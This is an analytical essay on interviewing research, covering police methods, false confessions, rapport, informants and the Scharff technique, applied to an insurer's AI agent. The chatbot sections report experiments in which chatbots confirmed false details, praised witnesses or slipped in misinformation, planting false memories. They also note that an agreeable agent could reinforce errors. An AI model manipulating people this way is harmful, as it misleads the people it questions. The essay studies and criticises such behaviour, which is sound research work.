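The College of Policing's *Investigative interviewing* (2013), the official guidance for England and Wales, describes a planning phase in which the interviewer works out what she needs to ask and which facts would prove the offence. She also lists possible defences, which gives her a reason to ask about them. At the equivalent point, an interviewer using the Reid technique has already decided that the suspect did it and prepares excuses for the crime.

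At the start of "engage and explain", everyone in the room gives their name for the recording. The interviewer tells the suspect why he is there ("You are here because you have been arrested for [offence]") and checks that he has understood. She cautions him that he may stay silent, but that a court may draw conclusions if he does. Then she lists the topics she wants to cover and explains that she will take notes, that there is no time limit, and that she will not interrupt. She may add that this is his chance to explain his involvement or lack of it.

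Much of this builds rapport, even though it sounds like administration. Promising not to interrupt and keeping that promise helps with coordination, and listening closely to the answers shows attention. Positivity can be modest. Schollum points out that interviewers must be courteous and open-minded but don't have to be friends with the people they interview. Her list of useful tactics includes asking how someone would like to be addressed, seeing to basic needs, finding common ground, and using similar language. An interviewer could easily fake the last two.

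Huang and Teoh induced students to cheat and then questioned the 57 who did. Students were more likely to confess when the interviewer built rapport by explaining the procedure and each person's role than when the interviewer tried to form a positive bond. With so few students, and no innocent ones, this is only a hint that explaining may work better than bonding, but it is encouraging for anyone who fears that honesty about an interview's purpose will ruin it.

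The account phase usually begins with an open prompt such as "tell me what happened". The interviewer lets the suspect pause and finish, then divides the account into topics and asks more specific questions about each. The College of Policing warns against forced-choice questions because people may guess or both options may be wrong. A witness asked whether a car was dark blue or light blue may have seen a medium blue one. The alternative question in the Reid technique has the same defect but is much more dangerous, because both of its options are confessions.

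The interviewer gets the suspect's full account before she challenges him with evidence that doesn't fit it. At closure she summarizes his account, lets him correct it, answers his questions and tells him what will happen next. Afterwards she evaluates how the account fits the rest of the investigation and how well she conducted the interview.

PEACE interviews can be firm. The College of Policing allows interviewers to be persistent and expects them to put their questions even to a suspect who has chosen silence. It also expects them to recognize the benefits of an early admission, including a possible lighter sentence for the defendant. This is uncomfortably close to the leniency that minimization implies, but the reduction is real and appears in published sentencing guidelines, so an interviewer who mentions it can describe it accurately. It might still tempt an innocent person who expects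 to be convicted anyway.

### What the experiments show

*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) is the best summary of the laboratory evidence. It updates a 2012 review by the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. It covers 29 experiments from 1996 to 2023 in which researchers accused people of something and knew whether they had done it. More than half used the cheating set-up of Russano and colleagues. In many of the rest, researchers told participants not to touch the ALT key on a computer, made the computer crash, and accused them of pressing it.

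The review compares accusatorial interrogation with information-gathering interviews and with direct questioning, in which the experimenter asks for a confession without special tactics. It reports the differences as odds ratios. The odds of a confession are the number of people who confess divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio is the odds under one method divided by the odds under another. In the cheating experiment, 6% of innocent students confessed with neither tactic, which gives odds of 6 to 94, or about 0.064. With minimization, 18% confessed, which gives odds of about 0.22, so the odds ratio is about 3.4.

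When confessions are common, an odds ratio can make a difference look larger than it is. Minimization raised confessions among guilty students from 46% to 81%, which is less than double, but the odds ratio is 5.

| Comparison | True confessions: odds ratio (95% interval) | False confessions: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Accusatorial against information-gathering | 0.55 (0.29 to 1.05) | 4.41 (1.77 to 10.97) |
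| Accusatorial against direct questioning | 1.33 (0.85 to 2.10) | 3.03 (1.83 to 5.02) |
| Information-gathering against direct questioning | 2.43 (1.29 to 4.59) | 0.69 (0.27 to 1.78) |

A ratio above 1 means the method named first produced more confessions. The interval shows the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, the two methods may be equally effective.

The most important figure is the ratio of 4.41. If 5% of innocent people confessed in information-gathering interviews, this ratio would mean that about 19% confessed in accusatorial ones. The ends of the interval correspond to about 9% and 37%. Both are above 5%, so the direction of the effect is clear, but its size is very uncertain.

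The review gives little support to the argument that accusatorial methods justify their additional false confessions by producing more true ones. Accusatorial interrogations produced fewer true confessions than information-gathering interviews, and even the top of the interval, 1.05, would give them hardly any advantage. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and Catlin and colleagues rate its certainty as low, so the plain-language summary slightly overstates the finding when it says that information-gathering produces more true confessions than accusation.

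Only five experiments compare accusation and information-gathering head to head for true confessions, and only seven do for false ones. Catlin and colleagues therefore used network meta-analysis, which adds indirect evidence. Experiments that compare each approach with direct questioning also indicate how the two would compare with each other. For false confessions, the odds ratio was 4.62 from the head-to-head experiments and 3.79 from the indirect evidence. This agreement is a good reason to trust the combined figure.

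### Minimization and the six-way comparison

Catlin and colleagues also ran a six-way comparison, which split the accusatorial methods into minimization, maximization (exaggerating how serious things are), evidence ploys (bluffing or lying about evidence) and mixtures of tactics. The odds of a false confession in information-gathering interviews were a quarter of the odds under minimization (odds ratio 0.25, interval 0.08 to 0.83).

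Compared with information-gathering, evidence ploys multiplied the odds of a false confession by 4.47 (1.46 to 13.68) and the odds of a true one by 0.37 (0.16 to 0.84). Mixtures of tactics multiplied the odds of a false confession by 4.67 (1.61 to 13.55). Evidence ploys and mixtures also produced significantly more false confessions than direct questioning, with odds ratios of about 3, but minimization did not.

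The six-way results for false confessions are much less reliable than the three-way ones because the direct and indirect evidence often disagreed. For example, the only experiment that directly compared evidence ploys with minimization found fewer false confessions from the ploys, while the indirect evidence suggested more. Three other comparisons also depended on a single experiment, and the result for minimization against information-gathering came largely from indirect evidence. The figure of 0.25 works better as support for other research on minimization than as a measurement.

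In one experiment, Eastwood and colleagues accused 80 people of cheating and either questioned them through open dialogue or offered them excuses for it, such as that they were probably just trying to be a good person. The two approaches were equally effective at getting true confessions, but the excuses produced significantly more false confessions than open dialogue, which produced none.

### How far the experiments reach

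Most of the 29 experiments used college students, a weakness Welner and colleagues criticized, and 69% took place in the United States. Wachi and colleagues did better than most by having police officers question 234 men from the general public. More of the guilty men confessed when officers built rapport than when they questioned them directly, and none of the innocent men confessed under any method. But the men chose whether to cheat, so the guilty and innocent groups may have differed in other ways.

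Whether people accept blame also depends on what they are accused of. In the original ALT-key experiment, between 35% and 100% of students accepted the blame, depending on how fast they had typed and whether a false witness claimed to have seen them. When other researchers accused 55 students of breaking a lamp, nobody confessed, even with a false witness. People can touch a key without noticing, but they usually know whether they have broken a lamp. Many of an insurer's questions are more like the one about the key, because people can be unsure of the answer. The woman with the flooded kitchen may honestly not know when she first noticed the drip.

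Catlin and colleagues found signs that researchers had left some unwelcome results about false confessions unpublished, mainly in comparisons of accusation with direct questioning. The estimated effects are also smaller than in the 2012 review. On a common scale, the gap in false confessions between accusation and information-gathering fell from 0.77 to 0.41. The team was already involved in the debate, since it includes several people who wrote the earlier review and two former managers of an FBI-led research programme on interrogation. But it published the smaller figures alongside the old ones, and the effects are still in the same direction.

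An information-gathering interview combines elements such as open questions, explanations, rapport and no presumption of guilt. The review can't separate their effects, so it doesn't show that friendliness produced the whole result. In one of the included studies, by Paton and colleagues, a friendly interviewer obtained more false confessions than a stern one from people wrongly accused of stealing a gift voucher.

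### Recordings of real interviews

Laurence Alison's team at the University of Liverpool has studied recordings of British police interviews with terrorism suspects, who have far more to lose by confessing than students in a laboratory. The team codes the interviews with a system called ORBIT (Observing Rapport-Based Interpersonal Techniques). Its first major study, *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results* (Alison, Alison and colleagues, 2013), examined 58 interrogators. A later study covered 804 tapes of interviews with 75 suspects, according to Medical Xpress (2020).

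ORBIT draws on motivational interviewing, a counselling method for helping people find their own reasons to change. CREST's *Building good rapport in interviews*, by the Liverpool researchers, sets out its five principles. The interviewer gives the suspect choices, accepts his account without judging it, adapts as it changes, draws out his thoughts without offering her own, and tries to understand his concerns. She does not demand that he cooperate. If he has a right to silence, she is telling the truth when she says that talking is up to him.

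Coders listen to a recording and rate how far the interviewer follows these principles. They also place her behaviour on two circles, one for helpful behaviour and one for harmful. One axis of each circle runs from cooperation to confrontation, and the other runs from giving way to taking control. An interviewer can therefore challenge a suspect helpfully or be friendly in a harmful way. Coders rate the suspect's behaviour similarly and then score the yield, which is the amount of relevant information the interview produces.

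*The impact of rapport on intelligence yield* summarizes an analysis of 418 of the terrorism interviews. Suspects tended to engage more constructively with interviewers who followed the principles, and suspects who did so gave more information. Even a little harmful behaviour by the interviewer was linked to less information. Rapport was also linked to fewer attempts to resist, such as answering "no comment" or claiming to have forgotten. Which behaviours are useful may change over time. According to *Eliciting human intelligence*, humility and asking for guidance were linked to better results in a first interview but not in the last one, when respect and trust were more strongly linked to good results.

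Giles, Alison and colleagues (2021), in *An Economic Evaluation of the Impact of Using Rapport-Based Interviewing Approaches*, divided 35 interviews with suspected child sexual abusers into 176 segments of about 15 minutes. They scored yield by counting 14 kinds of useful information, including passwords, hidden devices, other suspects and unknown victims. Yield again rose with helpful behaviour by interviewers and fell with harmful behaviour.

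CREST's article goes further and says that good interviewer behaviour produces good suspect behaviour. The recordings can't establish this, because nobody assigned interviewers to be warm or cold. It is easier to be pleasant to a suspect who has already decided to talk, and an interviewer may behave worse with one who stays silent for hours. Strong evidence might make the suspect talkative and the interviewer relaxed. The coders also rated the interviewer, the suspect and the yield from the same recording, so a productive interview may have made the interviewer seem more skilful. The interviewer and suspect probably influence each other.

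The British Psychological Society has described another correlational study, led by Jane Goodman-Delahunty, in which interrogators and former detainees recalled past sessions. Early disclosure was 14 times more likely when interrogators built rapport. But people who remember an interview as a success may well also remember it as friendlier than it was.

A high yield also doesn't show that what a suspect said is true. Giles and colleagues had no access to legal outcomes. The 29 terrorism suspects in the work CREST describes had all been convicted, so that sample can't show how often a method leads innocent people to confess. Laboratory experiments are still the better evidence on that question, despite their low stakes.

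### Is holding back evidence a kind of deception?

A PEACE interviewer can be open about her purpose and still keep quiet about what she knows. Her plan covers when to introduce each piece of evidence, and a technique called Strategic Use of Evidence depends on that timing. Suppose police find a man's fingerprint inside a burgled house. If the interviewer starts with the fingerprint, a burglar can invent a reason for it, such as a visit last month to quote for decorating. If she first asks whether he has ever been to the house, a real decorator will probably mention the visit, while a burglar may say he has never been there. She then shows him the fingerprint report and asks him to explain it.

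This could reasonably be called deception. The interviewer deliberately leaves the man ignorant of something that would change his answer, and she benefits from his ignorance. In Baier's view, a relationship is suspect when one side relies on qualities such as the other's ignorance.

But the disclosure test covers only the interviewer's identity, aims and methods. She could tell the man that she has evidence she won't show him yet because she wants to hear his own account first, and the method would still work. If he is innocent, he has a good reason to carry on, because his account will be more convincing if it matches evidence he hasn't seen. If he is guilty, he may decide to say nothing, as is his right. Inventing a fingerprint is different, because the trick fails as soon as he learns that it doesn't exist.

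Withholding evidence also doesn't give the suspect false information. His information is incomplete, as anyone questioned by the police can expect. If an interviewer pretends to have evidence, the suspect may sensibly conclude from that falsehood that denial is hopeless.

Still, an interviewer can deceive someone without stating a falsehood. Perillo and Kassin tested a bluff in which the experimenter hinted that incriminating evidence might exist, and it increased false confessions in all three of their experiments. Wilford and Wells found no effect from a similar bluff about unviewed camera footage. The mixed results are enough to make hints risky. An interviewer who doesn't mention a fingerprint should not suggest that the police have no evidence, or that they have a film of the burglary when they don't.

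The most serious objection is that an honest person with a poor memory can look like a liar. A man who has forgotten a brief visit will deny it and then be shown his fingerprint. PEACE reduces this danger by requiring the interviewer to clarify his account before she challenges it and then listen to his explanation, but she has to be willing to believe him. A lawyer also helps because, according to the College of Policing, legal advisers may step in to stop questions based on material that the police have neither disclosed nor summarized.

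So withholding differs from deceiving, as long as the interviewer holds back only evidence about the event. She shouldn't hold back facts the person needs to decide whether to talk, such as whether he is a suspect or how his answers could harm him. The insurer's agent could fairly ask the woman when the hose began to drip before showing her the plumber's photographs, if it had told her that it would compare her account with other evidence and that a slow leak might affect her cover. Withholding the possible effect on her cover would be much worse than withholding the photographs.

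### The Méndez Principles and current practice

In 2016 Juan Méndez, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on Torture, raised the problem of coercive questioning with the General Assembly. Demirden (2023) explains in *Psychology of Investigative Interviewing* that Méndez's appeal led experts to draft the Méndez Principles, published in 2021. The Principles offer governments an alternative to interrogation aimed at confessions. They combine rapport and openness with legal safeguards in the first hours of custody, including the right to silence and access to a lawyer. This combination is sensible because a pleasant manner does little for someone who doesn't know he can refuse to answer. However, Schell-Leugers and colleagues caution that little research exists on how well such guidelines protect suspects.

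A survey of European police covered 962 officers in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, Norway, Sweden and Spain. Only 2.6% said that the main goal of an interview was a confession. The rest chose the truth or accurate information.

Officers rated how often they used 27 techniques, from 1 for never to 5 for always. Treating suspects with respect averaged 4.32, and establishing rapport averaged 3.77, excluding Norway, which has no usable score for it. Officers reported withholding evidence much more often than deceiving suspects about it. Disclosing evidence strategically averaged 3.82, compared with 1.64 for pretending to have evidence and 1.26 for confronting a suspect with false evidence.

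These are self-reports from volunteer officers whom the researchers reached through police contacts, and people tend to describe themselves as they would like to be. The reports would also be hard to check in most of these countries. Across the whole sample, 54% said they did not usually record suspect interviews, although in Norway 91% said they always did.

Some of the answers suggest that officers did not always keep an open mind. Officers thought they could tell truth from lies 69% of the time, while people typically manage 54%. Only the Norwegians, at 55%, were realistic. Officers also estimated that 86% of suspects who stayed completely silent were guilty. An officer who believes this may be polite to a silent suspect and still presume he is guilty.

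Minimizing the seriousness of the offence was rare, averaging 1.72, though it reached 2.63 in one of Spain's two national police forces. Stressing the advantages of confessing was much more common, at 2.98, or roughly "sometimes". This could be honest advice or pressure, depending on whether the advantages are real and whether the officer would mention the disadvantages as readily.

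## Experiments on whether rapport brings out truth or agreement

PEACE and the Reid technique differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what friendliness does by itself. To isolate rapport, researchers have to vary only how friendly the interviewer is. Few have tried this, and their results seem to conflict. Friendliness helped witnesses remember more in one experiment but led them to back a false accusation in another.

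### A false accusation of cheating

Wright, Nash and Wade (2015), in *Encouraging eyewitnesses to falsely corroborate allegations*, recruited 72 students and staff at the University of Warwick for what they said was a gambling experiment. Each participant came to the laboratory in the morning and waited about five minutes while a computer restarted. The experimenter made small talk with half of them, asking about their journey and telling them a little about herself. She was cold to the other half, turning away and answering in monosyllables if they tried to talk to her.

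Each participant then sat next to a stranger who secretly worked for the researchers, and the two bet fake money on trivia questions. They took their winnings from a shared bank and paid their losses into it. The stranger played honestly.

When the participants came back about four hours later, the experimenter was as friendly or as cold as before. She told them that a video showed the stranger cheating. Half of them only heard this claim. The other half also watched the video, in which the researchers had replaced a green tick on the stranger's screen with a red cross, so that the stranger seemed to take money after a wrong answer.

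The experimenter then asked each participant to sign a statement that they had seen the cheating. She told them to sign only if they had seen it themselves, and said the department would use the statement to discipline the stranger. She added that this would let her claim back the money she had spent on that day's participants. If a participant resisted, she asked once more.

Although there had been no cheating to see, 36% of the participants signed at the first request and 53% had signed by the end. The table shows the percentage who signed in each group of 18.

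| Evidence | Cold, first request | Friendly, first request | Cold, both requests | Friendly, both requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter's word only | 6% | 44% | 22% | 56% |
| Experimenter's word and doctored video | 44% | 50% | 56% | 78% |

When participants had only the experimenter's word, ten of 18 eventually signed if she had been friendly, compared with four of 18 if she had been cold. That is two and a half times as many, which the paper's abstract rounds up to almost three times. At the first request, eight signed if she had been friendly and one if she had been cold. Friendliness alone got as many signatures as the doctored video alone.

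Wright and colleagues suggest that friendliness made the experimenter seem more trustworthy and her claim therefore more believable. The video may have worked the same way, which would explain why combining the two added little at the first request. They are cautious about this because the pattern disappeared after the second request. Some people may also have simply been doing a favour for someone they liked, who had told them she was out of pocket.

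Most of those who signed do not seem to have formed a false memory. When another accomplice later got participants talking about the incident, only seven of the 38 who had signed made up details of the cheating, such as seeing the stranger take money.

The experiment has some weaknesses besides its small groups. The experimenter was the lead author, so she knew what the study was testing. The researchers also replaced 21 people who had not found her friendly or unfriendly enough, 20 of whom she had treated coldly. People who don't mind a rude experimenter may be unusually obliging, so removing them could have made the cold groups look more resistant than they should. Nobody met a neutral experimenter, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from warmth and how much from rudeness.

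### Confessions to Japanese police officers

Friendliness seemed much safer when Japanese police officers questioned men in a version of Russano and colleagues' cheating experiment. *Effects of rapport building on confessions in an experimental paradigm* (Wachi et al., 2018) reports that 74 of the 114 men who cheated confessed, and that none of the 120 who refused to cheat confessed. A relationship-focused style had the same advantage over a control interview with or without a camera in the room.

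An earlier survey of almost 280 officers identified the relationship-focused style, along with evidence-focused, confrontational and undifferentiated styles. A University of Cambridge article on Wachi's research describes the relationship-focused style as listening closely and trying to form a good relationship with the suspect.

It is reassuring that no innocent man confessed in either kind of interview, but the sample was too small to rule out a low rate of false confessions. If 2.5% of innocent men would confess in such interviews, a sample of 120 would still include no false confessions about one time in 20. With none in either group, the experiment also can't show whether rapport makes false confessions rarer or more common. The innocent men had all just refused an accomplice's request to cheat. They remembered refusing and had shown that they could say no, so they may have been less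 likely to confess falsely than other innocent people.

Wachi also surveyed more than 290 people in Japanese prisons for serious crimes such as murder and kidnapping. The relationship-focused style seemed particularly effective with those who had planned to deny the crime or were undecided. People who confessed to officers who used it tended to say they did so out of guilt, not because of police pressure.

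Ikuo Hayashi, a doctor who confessed to taking part in the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, later wrote that he had felt reassured to have "someone who would understand my true intentions without prejudice". But Japanese police can hold suspects for 23 days before prosecutors charge them, and a sympathetic officer may matter more to someone held that long. A survey of convicted prisoners is also weak evidence of how innocent suspects respond to sympathy.

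### Friendliness and memory

Some kinds of friendliness seem to help witnesses, who can describe what they saw without having to agree with anybody. Nahouli, Dando and colleagues (2021), in *Rapport building and witness memory*, showed 80 adults a short film of a bar fight. The next day, one man interviewed all of them using the PEACE structure. He told them not to guess, asked for everything they could remember, and then asked open questions about the topics they had raised.

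The researchers varied two kinds of rapport, so each witness got one, both or neither. For behavioural rapport, the interviewer shook hands, leaned forward, made eye contact, smiled, nodded and spoke in a lively voice. For verbal rapport, he asked how the witness was feeling, exchanged personal information, promised to be patient, used the witness's name and summarized the answers.

Witnesses gave an average of 70 correct details with behavioural rapport and 62 without it. Errors rose from 14.1 to 15.7, which could easily be chance, and the share of details that were correct stayed at about 77%. Verbal rapport did not increase the number of correct details. It lowered accuracy from 88% to 84% in the free-recall phase, when witnesses spoke without being asked specific questions.

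This fall in accuracy may be a fluke. It was one result among about three dozen statistical tests, and verbal rapport had no significant effect on accuracy over the whole interview. It is also doubtful that the verbal techniques created any rapport when the interviewer used them alone. He asked people about their jobs in a monotone, sitting stiffly and hardly looking at them. They rated his friendliness at 2.60 out of 5, compared with 2.25 when he used no rapport techniques and 4.25 when he used only the behavioural ones.

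An AI agent that communicates by text can use only the verbal techniques. It can't nod or make eye contact, which were the behaviours that helped in the experiment. The woman with the flooded kitchen may find kind words more convincing than these witnesses did, because she can't see a blank face that contradicts them. But the experiment gives the insurer little reason to think that joking about the dog improved her memory.

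### Changing only how the interview begins

In everyday interviews, a friendly interviewer may also ask better questions, which makes it hard to separate the effect of rapport from that of the questions. The two experiments in *How multiple interviews and interview framing influence the development and maintenance of rapport* avoided this problem by changing only the introduction and asking the same open questions. In the accusatory introduction, the interviewer accused the suspect of wrongdoing and offered excuses for it. In the humanitarian introduction, the interviewer was respectful and explained that the aim was to gather information.

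In the first experiment, 52 students took part in cheating on a puzzle and then had two interviews, a few days apart. Students who heard a humanitarian introduction gave an average of 209 details in the first interview, compared with 131 for those who heard an accusatory one. They also reported more rapport (3.65 out of 5, compared with 3.35). The second interview went straight to the questions, and by the end of it the rapport score of the students who had heard the accusatory introduction had risen to 3.60. Rapport seems able to recover from a hostile start if the questions are fair.

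The number of details is a poor measure of honesty in this experiment, though. The experimenter had told the students to hide the cheating and pretend they had played a board game they had only read about, so some of the extra details may have been lies.

In the second experiment, 69 students playing suspects read a story in which they had smuggled equipment out of a military base, and other students interviewed them about it. Out of 32 possible details from the story, suspects accurately reported an average of 11.9 after a humanitarian introduction, 11.4 after an accusatory one, and 9.7 when the interviewer skipped the introduction. Only the difference between the humanitarian introduction and no introduction was statistically significant.

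These interviews lasted less than three minutes on average, so rapport had little time to have an effect. Even so, the small gap between accusation and respect suggests that much of the advantage of information-gathering interviews comes from their questions. The researchers reach a similar conclusion.

### Asking for an account or for assent

Most of these results make sense if rapport mainly makes people more willing to help. When an interviewer asks for an account, a willing witness tries harder to remember and says more. When she asks the witness to agree with something she has already decided, the easiest way to help her is to say yes. The interviewer in the bar-fight experiment had no preferred answer and told people not to guess, whereas the experimenter at Warwick named the culprit and explained how a signature would help her.

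Wright and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why friendliness protected witnesses in earlier research. Vallano and Schreiber Compo found that witnesses were less susceptible to misinformation if the interviewer first asked them a few friendly questions. Baxter, Boon and Marley found that people changed their answers less often for a friendly interviewer than for a firm one, perhaps because firmness made them anxious and they looked to the interviewer for clues. No particular answer helped the interviewer in either study.

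Another difference is that Vallano and Schreiber Compo's witnesses received the misinformation before the interview, while the Warwick participants heard it from the interviewer. Rapport may help people resist errors they picked up elsewhere but make it harder to resist errors from an interviewer they get on with.

The Japanese experiment fits this pattern less well, because an officer who accuses someone of cheating is also asking him to agree, yet rapport did not lead any innocent man to confess. But those men knew whether they had cheated, and a confession would have counted against them. At Warwick, participants were watching their own screens and could not be sure what the person next to them, who would be the one punished, had done. Rapport is probably most dangerous when people are unsure of the facts and someone else will suffer if they are wrong.

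In Paton and colleagues' experiment with the gift voucher, a friendly interviewer got more false confessions than a stern one, so having something to lose is not always enough protection. The explanation also rests on comparing separate experiments, none of which varied both the interviewer's friendliness and the kind of request. A direct test would have friendly and neutral interviewers question people about the same event, asking some what happened and asking others to agree with a false version of it.

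A few words can determine whether the insurer's agent prompts the woman to give her own account or just to agree. If the agent asks, "When did you first notice water under the machine?", she has to supply the date herself. "So it was already dripping at Christmas?" sounds like attentive listening, but it gives her a date to confirm. If she isn't sure and the agent has been kind to her, she may well say yes.

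Summaries like the one that closes a PEACE interview carry the same risk if they contain a mistake. A friendly agent that gets a date slightly wrong and asks "Is that correct?" invites the woman to agree with the wrong date. It would be safer to ask her what the summary got wrong or left out.

### Chatbots that question witnesses

An early experiment shows how strongly an AI interviewer can influence people when it asks them to agree with something and also rewards the answer. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security-camera film of a shop robbery. The team, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), included Elizabeth Loftus, who showed in the 1970s that the wording of a question can change what witnesses report.

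A control group of 50 took a memory test without an interview. The other 150 first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these was about a camera outside the shop where the robbers dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot. Fifty answered on a form, and 50 answered a chatbot that only asked the questions. The last 50 talked to a chatbot that used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to comment on their answers.

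The researchers had instructed this chatbot to confirm the false details. When a participant said yes to the question about the camera, it told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. Another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, but that the tattoo was easy to miss and the observation was still valuable. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

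The table shows how many of the five false details people accepted on average in the memory test.

| Condition | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 11% | 20% |
| Written form | 22% | 29% |
| Chatbot that only asked | 27% | 28% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36% | 37% |

On the day of the experiment, people who talked to the commenting chatbot accepted more than three times as many false details as the control group. A week later they accepted less than twice as many, because the control group was accepting more than before, but they were still more confident in the false details than the control group. The chatbot that only asked questions did not differ significantly from the written form on the first day, so the comments appear to have caused the additional errors.

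This experiment does not isolate the effect of rapport, because the commenting chatbot differed from the other one by claiming to have records and inventing further details as well as by giving praise. In an exploratory analysis, how trustworthy or empathetic people found the AI did not predict how many false memories they formed. The test also counted any answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale as a false memory, so some people counted as having false memories may only have been trusting what they took to be a police system. At Warwick, most people who agreed did not seem to believe what they had signed.

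GPT-4 is an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers instructed it to mislead. The result shows what a chatbot can do to witnesses when it is told to confirm errors, but not how often an ordinary interview agent would confirm them. An agent could still behave similarly without such instructions if it tended to agree with whatever people said. Warm praise for every answer would then reinforce wrong answers as well as right ones.

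Much of the same team later tested a subtler method in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 180 people in which chatbots slipped small pieces of misinformation into a conversation. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, this gave participants false memories of an article they had read and made them less confident in what they remembered correctly. An honest witness could leave such a conversation misinformed and less sure of the truth. The experiment tested memory only immediately afterwards, and the article had no personal importance to the participants.

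### A chatty manner and wrong information

Interviewers also give people information, such as what will happen to their claim, and a friendly manner can make false information more convincing. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got a wrong answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the conversational version more credible.

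In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an article for Penn State, where Sundar works, McVerry (2026) reports that this happened even with absurd false answers, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

The proposed explanation is that people normally assume an AI is mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and doesn't notice feelings. On this account, a conversational style increases trust by weakening that assumption, although the style is not evidence that the answer is right. Under the working definition of manipulation, a company that chose the style to increase trust would be bypassing people's reasoning.

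A single question and answer is too short to establish much rapport, so the experiment mostly concerns the positivity an agent can show in its first message. Liao and Sundar also supplied the errors themselves, because they were studying how people react to mistakes, not whether training a model to be warm causes it to make more of them.

The experiment also tested ways to check the answer. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before they could continue, and some could choose whether to click. The icon alone did not reduce trust, but people who clicked a button found the wrong information less credible. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the compulsory button is a better test of whether checking works.

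The insurer could also use a compulsory check. Before asking about the hose, the agent could require the woman to open the section of her policy on slow leaks. She would then have the terms in front of her when she answered, and would not have to judge the risk from the agent's tone.

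## Informants, the Scharff technique and undercover police friendships

Interviewers in the laboratory experiments knew their interviewees for a few days at most, and the interviewees could see who was questioning them. Police officers sometimes befriend a person for months or years, and they differ in how much they hide. A handler hides little from his informant. An interrogator who uses the Scharff technique hides what he wants to learn, and officers in a Canadian "Mr. Big" operation hide even that they are police.

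### Handlers and their informants

An informant secretly passes information to the police. In England and Wales, he deals with a handler, an officer who is legally responsible for his safety and welfare. Both of them know what the relationship is for, but the person the informant reports on does not, and may think he is confiding in a friend.

For *The impact of rapport on intelligence yield*, Jordan Nunan and colleagues analysed recordings of 105 phone calls from 2018 between handlers and informants in one English police force. The calls lasted seven minutes on average, and the handlers didn't know at the time that anyone would study them. The researchers counted how often each handler showed attention, positivity and coordination, the three classic components of rapport. They measured yield by counting details relevant to criminal intelligence. For example, a report that around 9 pm a woman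 was driving a car and dealing drugs in London counted as seven details. The average call produced 87 details.

| Component | Examples of what the researchers counted | Average per call | Correlation with yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Saying "uh huh", paraphrasing, probing for detail, summarizing | 24.8 | 0.83 |
| Positivity | Using the informant's preferred name, joking, showing empathy, sharing something personal | 12.2 | 0.19 |
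| Coordination | Inviting an account, pausing, agreeing, explaining what happens next | 10.1 | 0.21 |

A correlation of 1 means that two counts rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means no such link. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one count that goes with the other, which is 69% for attention but only 4% for positivity and 5% for coordination. The correlations with yield for coordination (0.21) and positivity (0.19) are practically the same, although the researchers attach importance to the fact that only the first was statistically significant.

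The way the calls were coded probably produces some of the link between attention and yield. A handler can paraphrase and probe more when the informant has more to tell him. The counts were also totals for the whole call, so a long call would tend to score highly on both. The calls came from only seven handlers and seven informants, so one talkative pair could have a large effect.

The weak result for positivity is consistent with an earlier study of 82 police interviews about sexual offences, which found no link between positivity and information. This may be because the handlers and informants already knew each other, and Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's model predicts that friendliness matters less by then. Friendliness may also make people willing to take the call, while the details they give depend on good questions. The insurer's agent may learn more from a careful follow-up about the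 leak than from a joke about the dog.

Informants also have a reason to embellish what they know, since British police paid them £22 million between 2011 and 2016.

### When an informant thinks he has a friend

For *Eliciting human intelligence*, much of the same team asked 24 counter-terrorism handlers how they build rapport. The handlers thought it essential, since an informant who doesn't like his handler can stop coming. Some of what they described is ordinary consideration. One handler rings to ask about something like a child's football match and deliberately asks for nothing else on that call. Another takes informants walking or to the motor racing without mentioning work, so that at the next meeting they feel he has invested in them. A colleague had learned in training to apply the psychology of selling, including liking and reciprocity. One handler said that people who recruit for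 extremist groups have quite similar skills.

One handler said that when he meets an informant he is that person's friend, and "they have to believe that", because people tell a friend more than they tell the authorities. But one of his informants had come to see him as a mate and was putting himself at risk, so he had to remind the man that the relationship was professional. The handler needed the informant to believe in the friendship when they talked, but to remember that it was a job when deciding what risks to take. This is a lot to expect of someone who has to keep the arrangement secret from his family and real friends.

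Friendliness has turned into dependence when an informant takes risks mainly to please the handler or keep his company. Handlers may find this hard to notice. One handler listed an informant's willingness to "go the 'extra mile'" as a sign of good rapport, but a dependent informant would do the same. English law provides some protection by requiring police to monitor an informant's welfare, but the handler, who is best placed to notice the dependence, also benefits from it.

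Even the facts a handler shares about himself may be false. Nunan and colleagues explain that handlers who need to reveal more to maintain rapport will consider a cover story, since real details could put them in danger. An informant who learned that his handler had made up his children might feel cheated, but he could sensibly keep working with him, because the main bargain would still be what he thought it was. Both studies describe the relationship from the handler's side, and neither asked the informants about any of this.

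### How the Scharff technique works

Hanns Scharff questioned captured Allied airmen for the German air force during the Second World War. His prisoners knew he was an enemy interrogator and expected threats, but he chatted with them instead. He did not press for answers, and he talked as though he already knew almost everything, which made keeping quiet seem pointless. When he wanted a particular fact, he made a claim and let the prisoner confirm or correct it. If the prisoner told him something new, he acted as though he already knew it.

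In a well-known story, Scharff wanted to know why American tracer bullets had begun to leave white smoke instead of red. He mentioned to a pilot that the Americans must be short of the right chemical. The pilot told him there was no shortage, and that the white smoke warned pilots that they were running out of ammunition. Because Scharff had not asked a question, the pilot had no reason to think he had revealed anything Scharff wanted to know.

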